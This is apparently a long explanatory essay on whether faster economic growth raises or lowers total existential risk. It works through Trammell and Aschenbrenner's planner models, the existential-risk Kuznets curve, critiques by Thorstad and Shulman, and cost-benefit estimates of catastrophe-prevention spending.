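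*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion, describes a harder case, in which the hazard is low today but a "risk mountain" lies ahead, with safety on the far side. If crossing it adds 3 to X, the chance of survival is 5%. Staying put at 0.01% a year gives a better chance over any period up to 30,000 years, so only someone concerned with longer periods should prefer to cross. For the long run, crossing at half speed is the worst plan, because it cuts the chance of survival to about 0.25%.

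Staying at the foot of the mountain would also mean enforcing a worldwide ban on dangerous research for thousands of years. If the ban eventually failed, people would still have to cross. But trying to stop at the foot would not be reckless, because a century's wait there would add only about 1% to their risk. Stopping halfway up would be reckless, because the hazard there is already high.

Returning to an earlier stage of development would not bring lasting safety if people then developed again. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then than now, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs, polluting industrialization and dangerous biotechnology again as they rebuilt. If the hazard rate was 0.1% a year, the years since 1949 carried about a 7% chance of catastrophe,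 and living through them ten times would carry a 54% chance.

People could avoid those repetitions by staying at the technology of 1924. Catastrophe would still be inevitable in the model, but it could take a very long time if the hazard were low enough. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, another forum post, gives a stronger reason to doubt this approach: a society can change even if its technology doesn't. A government could collapse or start a war with the weapons it already had. The post treats the choice between stopping and advancing as a tradeoff between risks, and leaves open which is safer.

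Slower growth can also make catastrophe certain where faster growth would have left some chance of avoiding it. Suppose that doubling the level of technology halves the hazard. If technology grows by 1% a year forever, the hazard shrinks fast enough that its total over all time is finite, and people might never suffer a catastrophe. If technology instead rises by the same amount each year, the hazard falls roughly like 1/t, which is slightly too slow to keep the total finite, so catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

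This matters even if the population merely stops growing. If β is 3, technology eventually grows like the cube root of time when the population is constant. The hazard would then have to fall faster than the cube of technology rises for humanity to have any chance of surviving forever.

### Why would the danger end?

All of this assumes that more advanced technology would eventually make the world safer. Thorstad objects that people who believe this have mostly asserted it without much argument, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that it has largely been "asserted without strong defense". People who consider the present dangerous usually point to the destructive power of new technology. But future technology will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the danger will keep growing. If technology has raised the hazard so far, speeding up its development relies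 on what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call a "blind hope" that the trend will reverse.

Protective technology is the most direct reason to expect a reversal. A world in which many people can engineer pathogens is safer if it can also detect new diseases quickly and develop vaccines against them. But some protective technologies bring new dangers. Thorstad gives the example of asteroid deflection, which Ord and others consider too risky to research because the same equipment could steer an asteroid towards Earth.

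The asteroid example is weak evidence against other defences, because asteroids are such a small threat that even a slight chance of misuse could outweigh the benefit of deflecting them. Human-made dangers are far larger, so a defence against engineered pathogens could be worth having even if it carried some risk of its own. No one knows whether defences will generally improve faster than weapons.

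Settling other planets is a weaker answer. It would protect humanity from a disaster confined to Earth, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković considers it the only realistic route to long-term survival. But Thorstad notes that most of the feared danger comes from people, and that Ord puts natural risk at only one in ten thousand over the next century. A group able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably send it to Mars too. Settlements around distant stars would have years of warning, but people will not build them for many millennia, and at a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has less than a 1% chance of lasting five thousand years.

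Sagan and Ord put more hope in wisdom. Ord compares humanity to a young person who could grow more prudent, patient and united, and Bostrom has suggested that an optimist might expect people to become more sensible about global risks this century. Thorstad finds these hopes vague and tries to estimate how much greater unity could achieve. China and India each have more than 15% of the world's people, and the United States has about 4%, so a government responsible for everyone would have at most about 25 times as many people to protect as any of these three has now. On this reasoning, it would consider existential risk at most about 25 times as important as they do. Thorstad puts the limit at twenty, which he thinks is far too small a change.

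That calculation seems to miss the main benefit of unity. A united world would have no rival powers to fight a nuclear war, which would remove some of the danger regardless of how much its government cared about the other risks. The harder problem is explaining how the world would unite. Thorstad also doubts that governments will become much more patient, since voters might reject leaders who cared far more about distant generations than the voters themselves did. He leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the danger, for example by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage the other risks.

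Whether slower growth prolongs the danger also depends on whether protective technology or wiser institutions would end it. New vaccines come from research, so slower research delays them. But international trust may take decades to build however fast technology advances. If trust ends the danger, slower technology need not prolong it, and might even give trust time to develop.

Thorstad sets a demanding standard because the papers are about whether reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable, which requires the later hazard to be extremely low. Slower growth can add to total risk even if the hazard falls only partway. Suppose it falls from 0.1% a year to 0.01% and stays there, so that humanity eventually goes extinct either way. If faster growth limits the dangerous period to 200 years, humanity has a 31% chance of surviving the next 10,000 years. If slower growth extends that period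 to 400 years, the chance is 26%.

The case against slower growth therefore needs a reason to expect some lasting fall in the hazard as technology advances. Protective technology could bring about such a fall, but nobody has shown that it will. Another possible reason is that richer societies will choose to pay for more safety, which Thorstad counts among the best arguments for an end to the time of perils.

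## Do richer societies buy more safety?

As people get richer, one more purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should be willing to give up a larger share of their income for safety. Economists call this a wealth effect. If it applies to existential risk, growth could make the world more dangerous for a while and later provide the money to make it safe.

### The rising value of life

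Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, asks how the theory of growth changes when new technologies can save lives or end them. Under the preferences economists usually assume, the value of life can rise faster than consumption, and society then prefers safety to further growth.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner value a year of life in technologically advanced countries today at four times what a person consumes in a year. On their assumptions about preferences, if consumption rises fourfold, the value of a year of life rises about tenfold, because people enjoy each year more and care less about the purchases they would give up to gain another year.

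Health spending fits this pattern. In a research summary also titled *Life and Growth*, Jones reports that US health spending rose from about 5% of GDP in 1960 to more than 17% in recent years. Part of that increase surely comes from peculiarities of the American system, but the share rose in every OECD country with data for the period. Hall and Jones's 2007 paper *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* argues that this is a rational response to higher incomes. On standard assumptions, a 1% rise in income raises health spending by well over 1%.

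This is only indirect evidence about existential risk. People who pay for medicine mostly buy extra years for themselves and their families, while protection against extinction benefits everyone, including those who don't pay for it.

The wealth effect can be used to argue for either slower or faster growth. Jones finds that the best rate of growth may be far below what is feasible, and in a version of the model where each invention might cause a catastrophe, growth eventually stops. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a rich society's "pivot to safety" as a reason to give safety more weight than faster growth. It also sets out an argument for faster growth that applies only to state risk. If people would spend much more on safety once they were rich enough, faster growth would get them to that point sooner, with fewer dangerous years along the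 way.

### A Kuznets curve for existential risk

In the 1950s, the economist Simon Kuznets suggested that inequality first rises and then falls as a country develops. Economists later found a similar pattern for some kinds of pollution and called it the environmental Kuznets curve. A poor country may accept dirty factories because it badly needs what they make, but as it grows richer it can more easily give up some output for cleaner air.

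In Nancy Stokey's 1998 model, pollution grows with the economy as long as cleaning it up costs more than it is worth, then falls sharply once society starts to act. Pollution can follow this path if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer. Aschenbrenner proposed in 2019 that existential risk might follow a similar path, an existential risk Kuznets curve.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner developed the idea into a model with an imagined planner, who decides at every moment how much consumption society should give up for safety. Two equations describe the options:

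C = A·x

δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β

A is the level of technology, which sets the most that society could consume. The planner chooses x, the share of that maximum that people consume. Society gives up the rest for safety. This includes spending on services such as pandemic detection and the output lost by banning dangerous production methods.

The hazard rate, δ, rises with technology if x stays the same, and α measures how quickly. β measures how strongly the hazard falls when society consumes less. (This is different from the earlier β, which measured how quickly ideas get harder to find.) δ̄ sets the overall scale of the hazard. In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard, and consuming 1% less reduces it by about 2%.

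The model requires β to exceed α, which means that society can always make itself safer by holding consumption steady and putting every further gain from technology into safety. If that were impossible, people could survive only by letting consumption fall towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as destroying civilization by other means. They also require β to exceed 1, so that the first sacrifices of consumption reduce the hazard more than later ones.

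The planner maximizes total future welfare, discounted by 2% a year and weighted by the chance that humanity survives to enjoy it. Welfare 200 years from now therefore counts for less than 2% as much as welfare today. The planner buys safety mainly for people living in the next century or so.

### Why safety comes late

At first, the planner buys no safety, because people are poor and need what they consume, and there is little risk to remove. The future is also worth less than it would be if technology were already more advanced, because the people in it will be less well off.

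Trammell and Aschenbrenner start their simulation in 1949, and the 75th year represents the present. Technology grows by 2% a year, and the hazard has reached about 0.1% a year. Solving the model with their settings shows why the planner still gives up no consumption to reduce it. Giving up 1% of consumption would lower the hazard from about 0.108% a year to 0.105%. The planner values the whole future at about 210 times this year's consumption, so the reduction is worth about 0.45% of a year's consumption, less than half of the 1% given up.

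By 2049, the hazard has risen to 0.18% a year and the future is worth about 280 times a year's consumption. The benefit of the same 1% sacrifice now just matches the consumption lost. After that, the planner gives up a growing share of what society could consume, and the hazard begins to fall.

The table shows the whole path, calculated from the model with the same settings.

| Year | Hazard per year | Share of possible consumption given up | Actual consumption (2024 = 1) |
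|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.11% | None | 1 |
| 2049 | 0.18% | None, but about to start | 1.6 |
| 2149 | 0.11% | 71% | 3.5 |
| 2249 | 0.07% | 92% | 7.6 |
| 2349 | 0.04% | 97.5% | 17 |

In this simulation, the chance of surviving forever, counting from today, is about 65%. Without any safety policy, it would be zero, because the hazard would pass 1% a year around 2135 and keep rising.

The hazard declines slowly after its peak. It takes a century to return to its present level, and in the long run it falls by only 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years. Around a quarter of the total risk comes after 2349. A time of perils like this would last for centuries, even with a planner in charge.

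People in the model also give up a great deal of consumption for safety. By 2349, they consume 17 times as much as people do today, but only a fortieth of what their technology would allow. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, but it shows how heavily the model's results depend on safety policy.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent only about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly one part in 700,000 of world consumption. They think this figure greatly understates the real sacrifice, because it excludes output lost to regulation and precautions that people take mainly against smaller disasters. Three centuries ago, such spending was presumably zero, since hardly anyone had thought that humans could cause their own extinction.

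In the basic model, safety spending and the hazard can't rise together, as they probably have over the last century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner fix this with a version in which the first precautions are extremely effective, so the planner always buys some safety and the hazard rises and falls smoothly. The long-run result is the same as in the basic model.

### Why γ has to exceed 1

Survival in the model depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone whose consumption has doubled. The simulation uses a γ of 1.5, which makes the extra dollar worth 35% as much.

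Once the planner starts buying safety, the last bit of consumption given up must be worth exactly the risk it removes. In symbols, with V for the value of the whole future:

C^(1−γ) = β·δ·V

The left side is the welfare gained, per unit of proportional increase, when consumption rises slightly. The right side is the expected loss from the extra risk. Rearranging gives the hazard that the planner accepts:

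δ = C^(1−γ) / (β·V)

If γ is above 1, there is an upper limit to how good consumption can make a person's life. Another 1% of consumption eventually adds almost nothing, but a catastrophe would still destroy a future that is nearly as valuable as possible. The planner therefore accepts less and less risk for the sake of consumption, and the hazard falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving forever.

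Below 1, the value of consumption has no upper limit. Another 1% of consumption keeps adding about the same fraction to the value of the future, so it remains worth the same risk. The hazard settles at a constant level, which makes eventual catastrophe certain. At exactly 1, the hazard falls in inverse proportion to time, which is slightly too slow to avoid eventual catastrophe.

The next table shows results for different values of γ, with the simulation's other settings unchanged. The simulation assumes that people today consume about nine times the amount at which life would be barely worth living.

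| γ | Value of a year of life today, in years of consumption | The same if people were 100 times richer | Hazard in the long run | Can humanity survive forever? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 | Settles at 0.5% a year | No |
| 1 | 2.2 | 6.8 | Falls like 1/t | No |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 58 | Falls by 0.4% a year | Yes |
| 2 | 8.0 | 895 | Falls by 0.7% a year | Yes |

If γ were 0.5, growth would shorten humanity's expected future, because it would raise the hazard to about five times its present level.

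Economists estimate γ from people's choices about saving, investment and work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central value from research on the wider economy and cite studies by Robert Hall, Deborah Lucas and Raj Chetty in support of a γ above 1. But Chetty's study of how working hours respond to wages mainly sets an upper limit of about 2, and its central estimate is about 1, which is at the threshold.

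All such studies also cover people at today's incomes or lower, while survival in the model depends on the preferences of people many times richer. We also can't infer from rising health spending which side of the threshold γ is on, because the value of life rises relative to consumption even when γ is 0.5, as the table shows.

2PM sums up the theory as growth building "its own seatbelts", which leaves out the condition on γ and the condition that safety measures can keep up with the dangers of new technology.

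### How much does the 65% depend on the settings?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the simulation's settings to match evidence and others to make the curve easy to see. Their present hazard of 0.1% a year is Stern's assumption. Solving the model again with the superforecasters' estimate of 0.013% gives a survival probability of about 80%, and using Ord's 0.18% gives 61%.

A fourteenfold difference in present danger therefore changes the chance of survival by less than 20 percentage points. This is because the planner in the safer world buys no safety until about 2113 and lets the hazard climb to six times its present level in the meantime.

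How fast the hazard falls also depends on the cost of safety. In another version of the model, society protects each unit of production with several independent safeguards, and a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. Each added safeguard removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, which makes safety much cheaper. With γ at 1.5 and growth at 2%, the hazard eventually falls by 1% a year instead of 0.4%, and people keep much more of their potential consumption.

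The simulation's β of 2 also looks far too low for the first precautions. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2024) estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would cut the chance of catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85%. That would remove about 5% of the risk for 0.06% of the world's consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that β would have to be at least 87 for so little spending to reduce the risk that much. With a β that high, the planner would already be buying safety today, so if the estimate is even roughly right, governments are holding back for some reason other than poverty.

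Spending on safety may also take time to work. In the planner's model, giving up consumption lowers the hazard immediately, but people often have to discover a form of protection before they can buy it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) instead treats safety at an AI company as knowledge that accumulates through research. In its main scenario, the company has to cut the hazard of its most advanced system about 57-fold to meet a proposed limit on risk, which takes at least 17 months even if all of its computing power goes into safety research.

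Gan points out that nobody has measured how much such research reduces the hazard. A society could become rich and willing to pay for safety but have to wait for protection that didn't exist yet. This is a reason to start research before the planner in the basic model would spend anything.

The simulation comes from the December 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*. In the December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner keep the Kuznets curve as one of two ways development can lower risk, the other being better protective technology. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". A society growing more slowly than this rate could consume more and face less risk by speeding up.

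### What slower growth would cost

A short change in the pace of progress makes little difference in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. In one case, technology suddenly leaps ten years ahead, becoming about 22% more advanced. The hazard jumps at once, but humanity skips ten years of risk at around 0.1% a year. The chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points.

A permanent slowdown reduces the chance of survival far more. Halving the growth rate from now on doubles the cumulative risk, even if the planner buys as much safety at each level of technology as before. Doubling the risk squares the probability of survival, which falls from 65% to about 42%. This calculation and all but the first two rows of the next table are worked out from the model and do not appear in the paper.

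| Path of technology from today | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|
| Leap of ten years, then 2% growth | 65.7% |
| 2% growth throughout | 65% |
| Ten-year standstill now, then 2% growth | 64.3% |
| Ten-year standstill at the peak of the hazard, then 2% growth | 63.9% |
| 1% growth for a century, then 2% | about 60% |
| 1% growth forever | at most 42% |
| Permanent standstill | 0 |

Halving growth forever would greatly reduce the chance of survival under either estimate of the present hazard. That chance would fall from 80% to about 64% with the superforecasters' estimate, and from 61% to about 37% with Ord's.

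The 42% is an upper limit because slower growth also weakens safety policy. In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that what people lose by giving up consumption depends only on how rich they are now, while the benefit depends on how good a future they are protecting. If people expect slower growth, the planner expects a less valuable future and so buys less safety at the same level of technology. This can happen before growth actually slows.

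In this simulation, slower growth has little effect on policy. With 1% growth, the planner starts buying safety after about 53 years instead of 25, almost entirely because technology takes longer to reach the level at which safety is worth buying. The weaker policy itself lowers the chance of survival by only about half a percentage point. With γ at 1.5, today's consumption already provides two thirds of the maximum welfare that consumption could provide, so faster growth can't make the future much more valuable.

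Caring more about the future would improve safety more than being richer would. Late in the simulation, making society permanently 10% richer lowers the hazard by about 2%, while dividing the planner's discount rate by 1.1 lowers it by about 7%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the two changes have equal effects only at a higher γ, which is 3 with these settings.

Population decline could affect the discount rate as well as economic growth. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare gives less weight to a future with fewer people. A population decline of 1% a year has the same effect as raising the discount rate from 2% to 3%. At an advanced level of technology, the planner would then accept a hazard about 38% higher. A planner who cared only about the average person's welfare would not make this adjustment.

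Growth can also slow so much that no safety policy of this kind is enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that if growth is no longer exponential, technology must rise faster than the fifth power of time for survival to remain possible under the simulation's settings. With a constant population, technology eventually rises only in proportion to the cube root of time, which is far too slow. In that case, starting from 2% growth today, humanity would have only about a 20% chance of surviving the next thousand years under the planner's policy, compared with 66% if growth stayed at 2%.

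If the population shrinks by 1% a year and technology starts from the same 2% growth, technology stops improving at about 1.9 times today's level. In the simulation, the hazard peaks when technology reaches about 1.65 times today's level. By the time progress stops, the planner would be giving up about 6% of consumption for safety, but the hazard would stay near 0.18% a year for as long as humanity lasted. The two technology levels happen to be close because of the simulation's settings. Still, a society could become rich enough to create serious dangers and then stop growing before it was rich enough to pay to remove them.

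## Do real governments act like the models' planner?

The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model considers the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone, has no rivals, and starts spending on safety as soon as the benefit exceeds the cost. In reality, nearly two hundred governments make these decisions, along with companies that compete with one another. If they don't spend more on safety as they get richer, growth brings new dangers without the protection that follows it in the model.

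### Who pays for everyone's safety?

In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh lists reasons why governments spend too little on preventing extinction. A country that makes its laboratories safer protects the whole world but pays the full cost, so each government has a reason to wait for the others. People who are not yet born have the most to lose, but they can't vote, sue or buy insurance. Companies profit from powerful new technology, while much of the benefit of safeguards goes to others, including competitors. Nobody has long records for extinction like those insurers have for house fires. A government that prevents a disaster also has little to show voters.

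Getting richer doesn't remove these problems, but it could still lead governments to spend more on safety. Suppose a country has 4% of the world's people, as the United States does, and cares only about its own citizens. It then counts only 4% of the benefit of its safety measures. If people value safety ten times as much when they are richer, the benefit the country counts also grows tenfold. The country therefore spends more on safety as its income rises, although it spends too little at every level of income.

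Aschenbrenner announced the first draft of the theory in a forum post, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019). In the replies, Trammell suggested comparing the effect of faster growth with that of better coordination between countries. The later planner model allows a rough version of that comparison. With the settings used earlier, but the world divided into 25 equal countries, each country weighs the consumption it gives up against the benefit to its own people alone. The countries start buying safety around 2170 instead of 2049. The hazard peaks at about 2% a year instead of 0.18%, and the chance of surviving forever falls from 65% to about 1%.

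Faster growth still helps in this divided world, because the hazard eventually falls at the same rate as before. At half the growth rate, the chance of survival would be roughly one in ten thousand. But coordination matters far more than growth. Thorstad considered a twentyfold increase in a government's concern for existential risk much too small to end the time of perils. In this model, an increase of about that size changes survival from almost hopeless to likely.

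### Accepting danger in order to win

Rivalry is a harder problem for the wealth argument. Carl Shulman, in a 2020 comment quoted under leopold's post, objected that treating risk policy as one collective decision is "assuming away approximately all of the problem". He pointed out that if the world decided together how much to spend on detonating nuclear bombs in war, it would spend nothing, and nobody would have built the arsenals. Countries and companies take such risks because they fear losing to a competitor, and being conquered is a disaster at any level of income.

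An example shows why wealth might make no difference. Suppose an arms programme adds one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, but cuts a country's risk of defeat from 10% to 5%. If its leaders consider defeat half as bad as extinction, a five-point cut in the risk of defeat is worth as much to them as a 2.5-point cut in the risk of extinction. That outweighs the added point of extinction risk, so they go ahead. If the country becomes ten times richer, it has more to lose from both extinction and defeat, and its leaders will make the same choice as long as they still consider defeat half as bad.

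Caring more about the future would not necessarily help either. A government that expects a hostile ideology to rule for a thousand years after a defeat has even more reason to take risks to avoid defeat.

Companies developing AI may face a similar problem. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad, human-level abilities. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put more into speed, which raises the risk of disaster once one of them succeeds. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, presumably because each would rather win than lose to another.

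In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of disaster on one side of that critical market size and raises it on the other. The model covers firms in a single race, so it doesn't show how whole societies respond to wealth over centuries. It still bears on the wealth argument, because it shows that being able to afford safety doesn't guarantee it.

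The history of nuclear weapons fits Shulman's account better than it fits the models' planner. The two superpowers grew richer for four decades after 1945 while building tens of thousands of warheads. The world's stockpile then fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today. Most of that fall followed the easing and end of the Cold War and is hard to explain by rising incomes. Growiec and Prettner make the same reservation about the existential risk Kuznets curve, saying that societies would move along it unless something such as a lack of coordination prevented them.

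### How much would ordinary cost-benefit analysis support?

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments spend much less on preventing catastrophes than standard cost-benefit analysis would justify. Governments therefore fall short of their own usual standards as well as the planner's, which may be too demanding. Shulman and Thornley don't rely on the argument made by longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future. They think democratic governments can't base policy on that argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

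Their $400 billion programme, described earlier, would cut the risk of catastrophe over a decade by at least a tenth of a percentage point. For about 340 million Americans, that is equivalent to saving 340,000 lives. The programme would be worth its cost if the government valued each life at $1.2 million or more. American policymakers use about $10 million, which makes the benefit more than eight times the cost.

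Shulman and Thornley's conservative estimate of the benefit is $646 billion, or 1.6 times the cost. A finance ministry might still reject a project with that ratio, since government programmes often cost more and achieve less than planned. The case is much stronger using the usual value of a life, provided the programme reduces the risk by as much as Shulman and Thornley expect.

Charles Jones makes a similar calculation for AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head in the United States. If the risk is spread over twenty years, that comes to $5,000 per person per year, or more than 5% of GDP. This assumes the money removes the whole risk. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, spending about half a percent of GDP would be worthwhile.

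Jones also works out the best level of spending in a fuller model. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, his main calculation gives more than 8% of GDP a year, even for people who care only about themselves. Some other settings give 1%.

The next table compares these figures with Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020. The table assumes an American GDP of $30 trillion.

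| Basis | Spending per year | Compared with $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley's programme | $40 billion | 400 times |
| Jones, 1% of American GDP | $300 billion | 3,000 times |
| Jones, 5% of American GDP | $1.5 trillion | 15,000 times |
| Jones, 8% of American GDP | $2.4 trillion | 24,000 times |

Ord's figure is out of date and too low, but even if actual spending were a hundred times higher, it would be only a quarter of what Shulman and Thornley recommend. Jones's larger figures are less certain, because nobody knows whether AI safety research could use a trillion dollars a year productively. A government unsure of that could reasonably start with far less than 5% of GDP.

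### What have rich societies paid for?

The COVID-19 pandemic provides evidence for both sides. Leigh points out that SARS, swine flu, MERS, Ebola and Zika had all been warnings, yet in early 2020 many rich countries lacked protective equipment, tests and plans for a surge of patients. They could easily have afforded all of these, and a wealthy planner would have paid for them years earlier.

Once the disease arrived, the same countries gave up a great deal. According to Jones, the United States effectively spent about 4% of GDP, in lost economic activity, on a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Avoiding the whole risk would have been worth $30,000 per person at the usual value of a life, so the loss of roughly $2,500 per person was worthwhile if it prevented about one death in twelve. Governments chose only part of this loss, since some of it came from frightened people staying at home. Still,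 few poor societies could have afforded to shut down so much of their economies.

Rich countries therefore seem willing to pay for safety, but often only once they can see the danger. This is a serious weakness when the danger is extinction, because nobody would be left to respond. Smaller disasters could still serve as warnings, though five outbreaks before COVID-19 were not enough warning.

Countries acted much earlier to protect the ozone layer. In 1987, they agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying it, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty. Rich countries cut their use first and paid into a fund that helped poorer ones follow. This looks like the behaviour the wealth argument predicts. But industry soon found affordable substitutes, and no country feared that giving up the chemicals would weaken it militarily. Agreement is much harder to reach on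 dangerous technologies that have military uses.

Climate policy lies somewhere in between. *High risk, low reward* describes wide agreement that rising wealth will not prevent irresponsible levels of environmental harm. But Thorstad thinks rising wealth may be enough to rule out the most extreme scenarios, with 10 to 20°C of warming. A response that is far too weak by ordinary standards can therefore still remove much of the existential risk.

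Broader evidence also suggests that attitudes change with income. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes the data as consistent with models in which societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth. It also quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that banning technology was contrary to "the whole ethos of the industrial age" and expected people to adapt as they went. Rich countries have since made it routine to test medicines and aircraft before they can be sold. Those rules mostly protect a country's own citizens from its own products, so they are weak evidence about whether rivals would restrain themselves.

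### Would people act if they took the danger seriously?

Ignorance could explain some of the underspending. People easily dismiss a danger that has never happened, and better information might persuade them to spend more. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that it could also reduce spending, because people who come to believe that the world may end soon have less reason to invest in the future.

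Their model separates the risk of dying alone from the risk of dying with everyone else. Suppose the first is 1% a year and the second is 0.1%. A selfish person counts both risks and discounts the future by about 1.1% a year. A person who cares as much about later generations as about the present one also values savings that only descendants will live to enjoy. If births replace deaths exactly, only the 0.1% remains in that person's discount rate, because extinction would leave no descendants to benefit.

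A higher risk of extinction therefore makes everyone in the model more impatient, whether they care about themselves, their families or society as a whole. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat weakens the incentive to prevent it.

That conclusion holds for a measure that removes a fixed amount of risk, because a more dangerous world has a shorter future to protect. But a more dangerous world usually also has more risk to remove. Suppose a defence takes thirty years to build and then permanently halves the hazard. With a 2% discount rate for reasons other than this hazard, the defence is worth the following amounts, in years of present welfare.

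| Hazard before the defence is ready | Value of the defence |
|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 0.6 years |
| 1% a year | 2.7 years |
| 10% a year | 0.2 years |

The incentive grows with the hazard until the hazard is a little over 1% a year, then shrinks. The estimates of present risk discussed earlier are all below 0.2% a year. At those levels, a higher estimate should increase support for a defence of this kind, so the paradox is unlikely to be the main reason for today's low spending. It could matter more if people came to expect catastrophe within a decade or so. The planner's model already allows for this kind of impatience.

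### Can money buy the right kind of safety?

Even a willing government has to know what to restrict and what to buy. In the 2019 draft, the hazard depended on two kinds of output:

δ = δ̄·C^ε·H^(−β)

C is society's output of consumption goods, and H is its output of safety measures. ε and β measure how strongly C and H, respectively, affect the hazard.

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that it is wrong to treat consumption as the cause of existential risk. Consumption does drive climate change, because people burn fuel to make and use goods. But those who think existential risk is high mostly fear AI and engineered pathogens, and these dangers grow with technical knowledge. People could give up holidays and new cars without reducing either danger. Aschenbrenner's results for consumption might not hold for technology, which raises output in both the consumption and safety sectors.

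Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that their later model is robust to this criticism. They are right, because the later hazard rate depends directly on the level of technology. Thorstad also doubts that society can always make itself safer by moving people and money into safety work. With present technology, no number of workers could deflect a large asteroid. In the later model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner simply assume that more spending can always lower the hazard. An appendix replaces the exact equations with more general ones but keeps a weaker form of that assumption.

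The first draft's model also assumes that people live forever and that the economy has no machines or buildings, but more realistic assumptions would be unlikely to change the main results. A very advanced society might produce all its goods with little labour and need most people to watch over dangerous equipment, so the prediction that almost everyone will eventually work on safety may be less absurd than it sounds.

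The fixed values of ε and β are a bigger weakness. In the first draft, catastrophe is inevitable if ε is much larger than β, but both values could change. Advanced AI might make protection far cheaper, or people might switch to goods that are less dangerous to produce. The equation also leaves out the order in which technologies arrive and the stability of governments, which could matter more than either number. There is hardly any evidence to check the equation against. The percentages such models produce are poor forecasts and are best used to compare assumptions.

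### When would bad policy make slower growth safer?

If governments spend too little on safety, whether slower growth is safer depends on what eventually causes them to act. If they act once people are rich enough, slower growth delays action. If they act on a certain date, perhaps because a long rivalry ends, faster growth makes technology more dangerous by then.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an extreme example of the second case. The hazard is proportional to technology multiplied by 1/(1 + t)², a factor that represents safeguards improving with time alone. The total hazard over all time is finite, and humanity might survive forever, if technology grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t. With faster growth, such as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. The dividing line is growth in proportion to 1 + t, which also makes the total infinite.

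The earlier simulation shows how long such a failure would have to last. Suppose governments do nothing until a fixed date, however rich they are, and then behave exactly like the planner. The planner would start in 2049. This date is calculated from the model and does not appear in the paper.

| Safety policy begins | Chance of survival with 2% growth | With 1% growth forever | With 1% growth until policy begins, then 2% |
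|---|---|---|---|
| 2049 | 65% | 42% | 64% |
| 2099 | 60% | 41% | 61% |
| 2149 | 42% | 39% | 55% |
| 2199 | 14% | 33% | 44% |
| 2249 | Under 1% | 23% | 31% |

A fifty-year delay does surprisingly little damage because the hazard is still fairly low, but the damage grows quickly after that. A permanent slowdown becomes safer if governments fail to act for more than about 110 years after 2049. A slowdown that ends when governments act is already slightly better with a fifty-year delay, but it requires growth to recover at the right moment, which is unlikely if a shrinking population caused the slowdown.

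The table assumes that governments match the planner as soon as they begin. This is optimistic, because a government that began in 2149 would have to give up about 70% of potential consumption immediately. The table also assumes that growing richer has no influence on when governments begin, which is pessimistic. It leaves out protective technology, such as vaccines, that growth can bring and people buy for their own reasons.

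The wealth argument can therefore hold even if governments start late, ignore other countries' citizens and spend far less than they should, as long as they eventually spend more on safety because they are richer. For slower growth to lower total risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write, the policy failure must be "severe and lasting enough to outweigh this potentially large benefit". An arms race that continues no matter how rich the rivals become could be such a failure.

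## What if inventing new technology is the danger?

So far, the case for faster growth rests on state risk. If the danger comes instead from trying out inventions for the first time, faster growth may only make the same trials happen sooner.

### Would a halt be safe?

Readers of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft soon raised this point. Replying to leopold's post, riceissa imagined that growth stopped for a thousand years. In the draft's model, the hazard would stay constant and the total risk would keep rising. riceissa expected the hazard to fall nearly to zero instead, because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. riceissa also doubted the model's implication that an instant leap to the final level of technology could be almost safe.

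riceissa compared the problem to the question of whether to walk or run in the rain. Running keeps a person drier in ordinary rain because it shortens the time outside. If the raindrops hung motionless in the air, a runner would hit as many of them as a walker.

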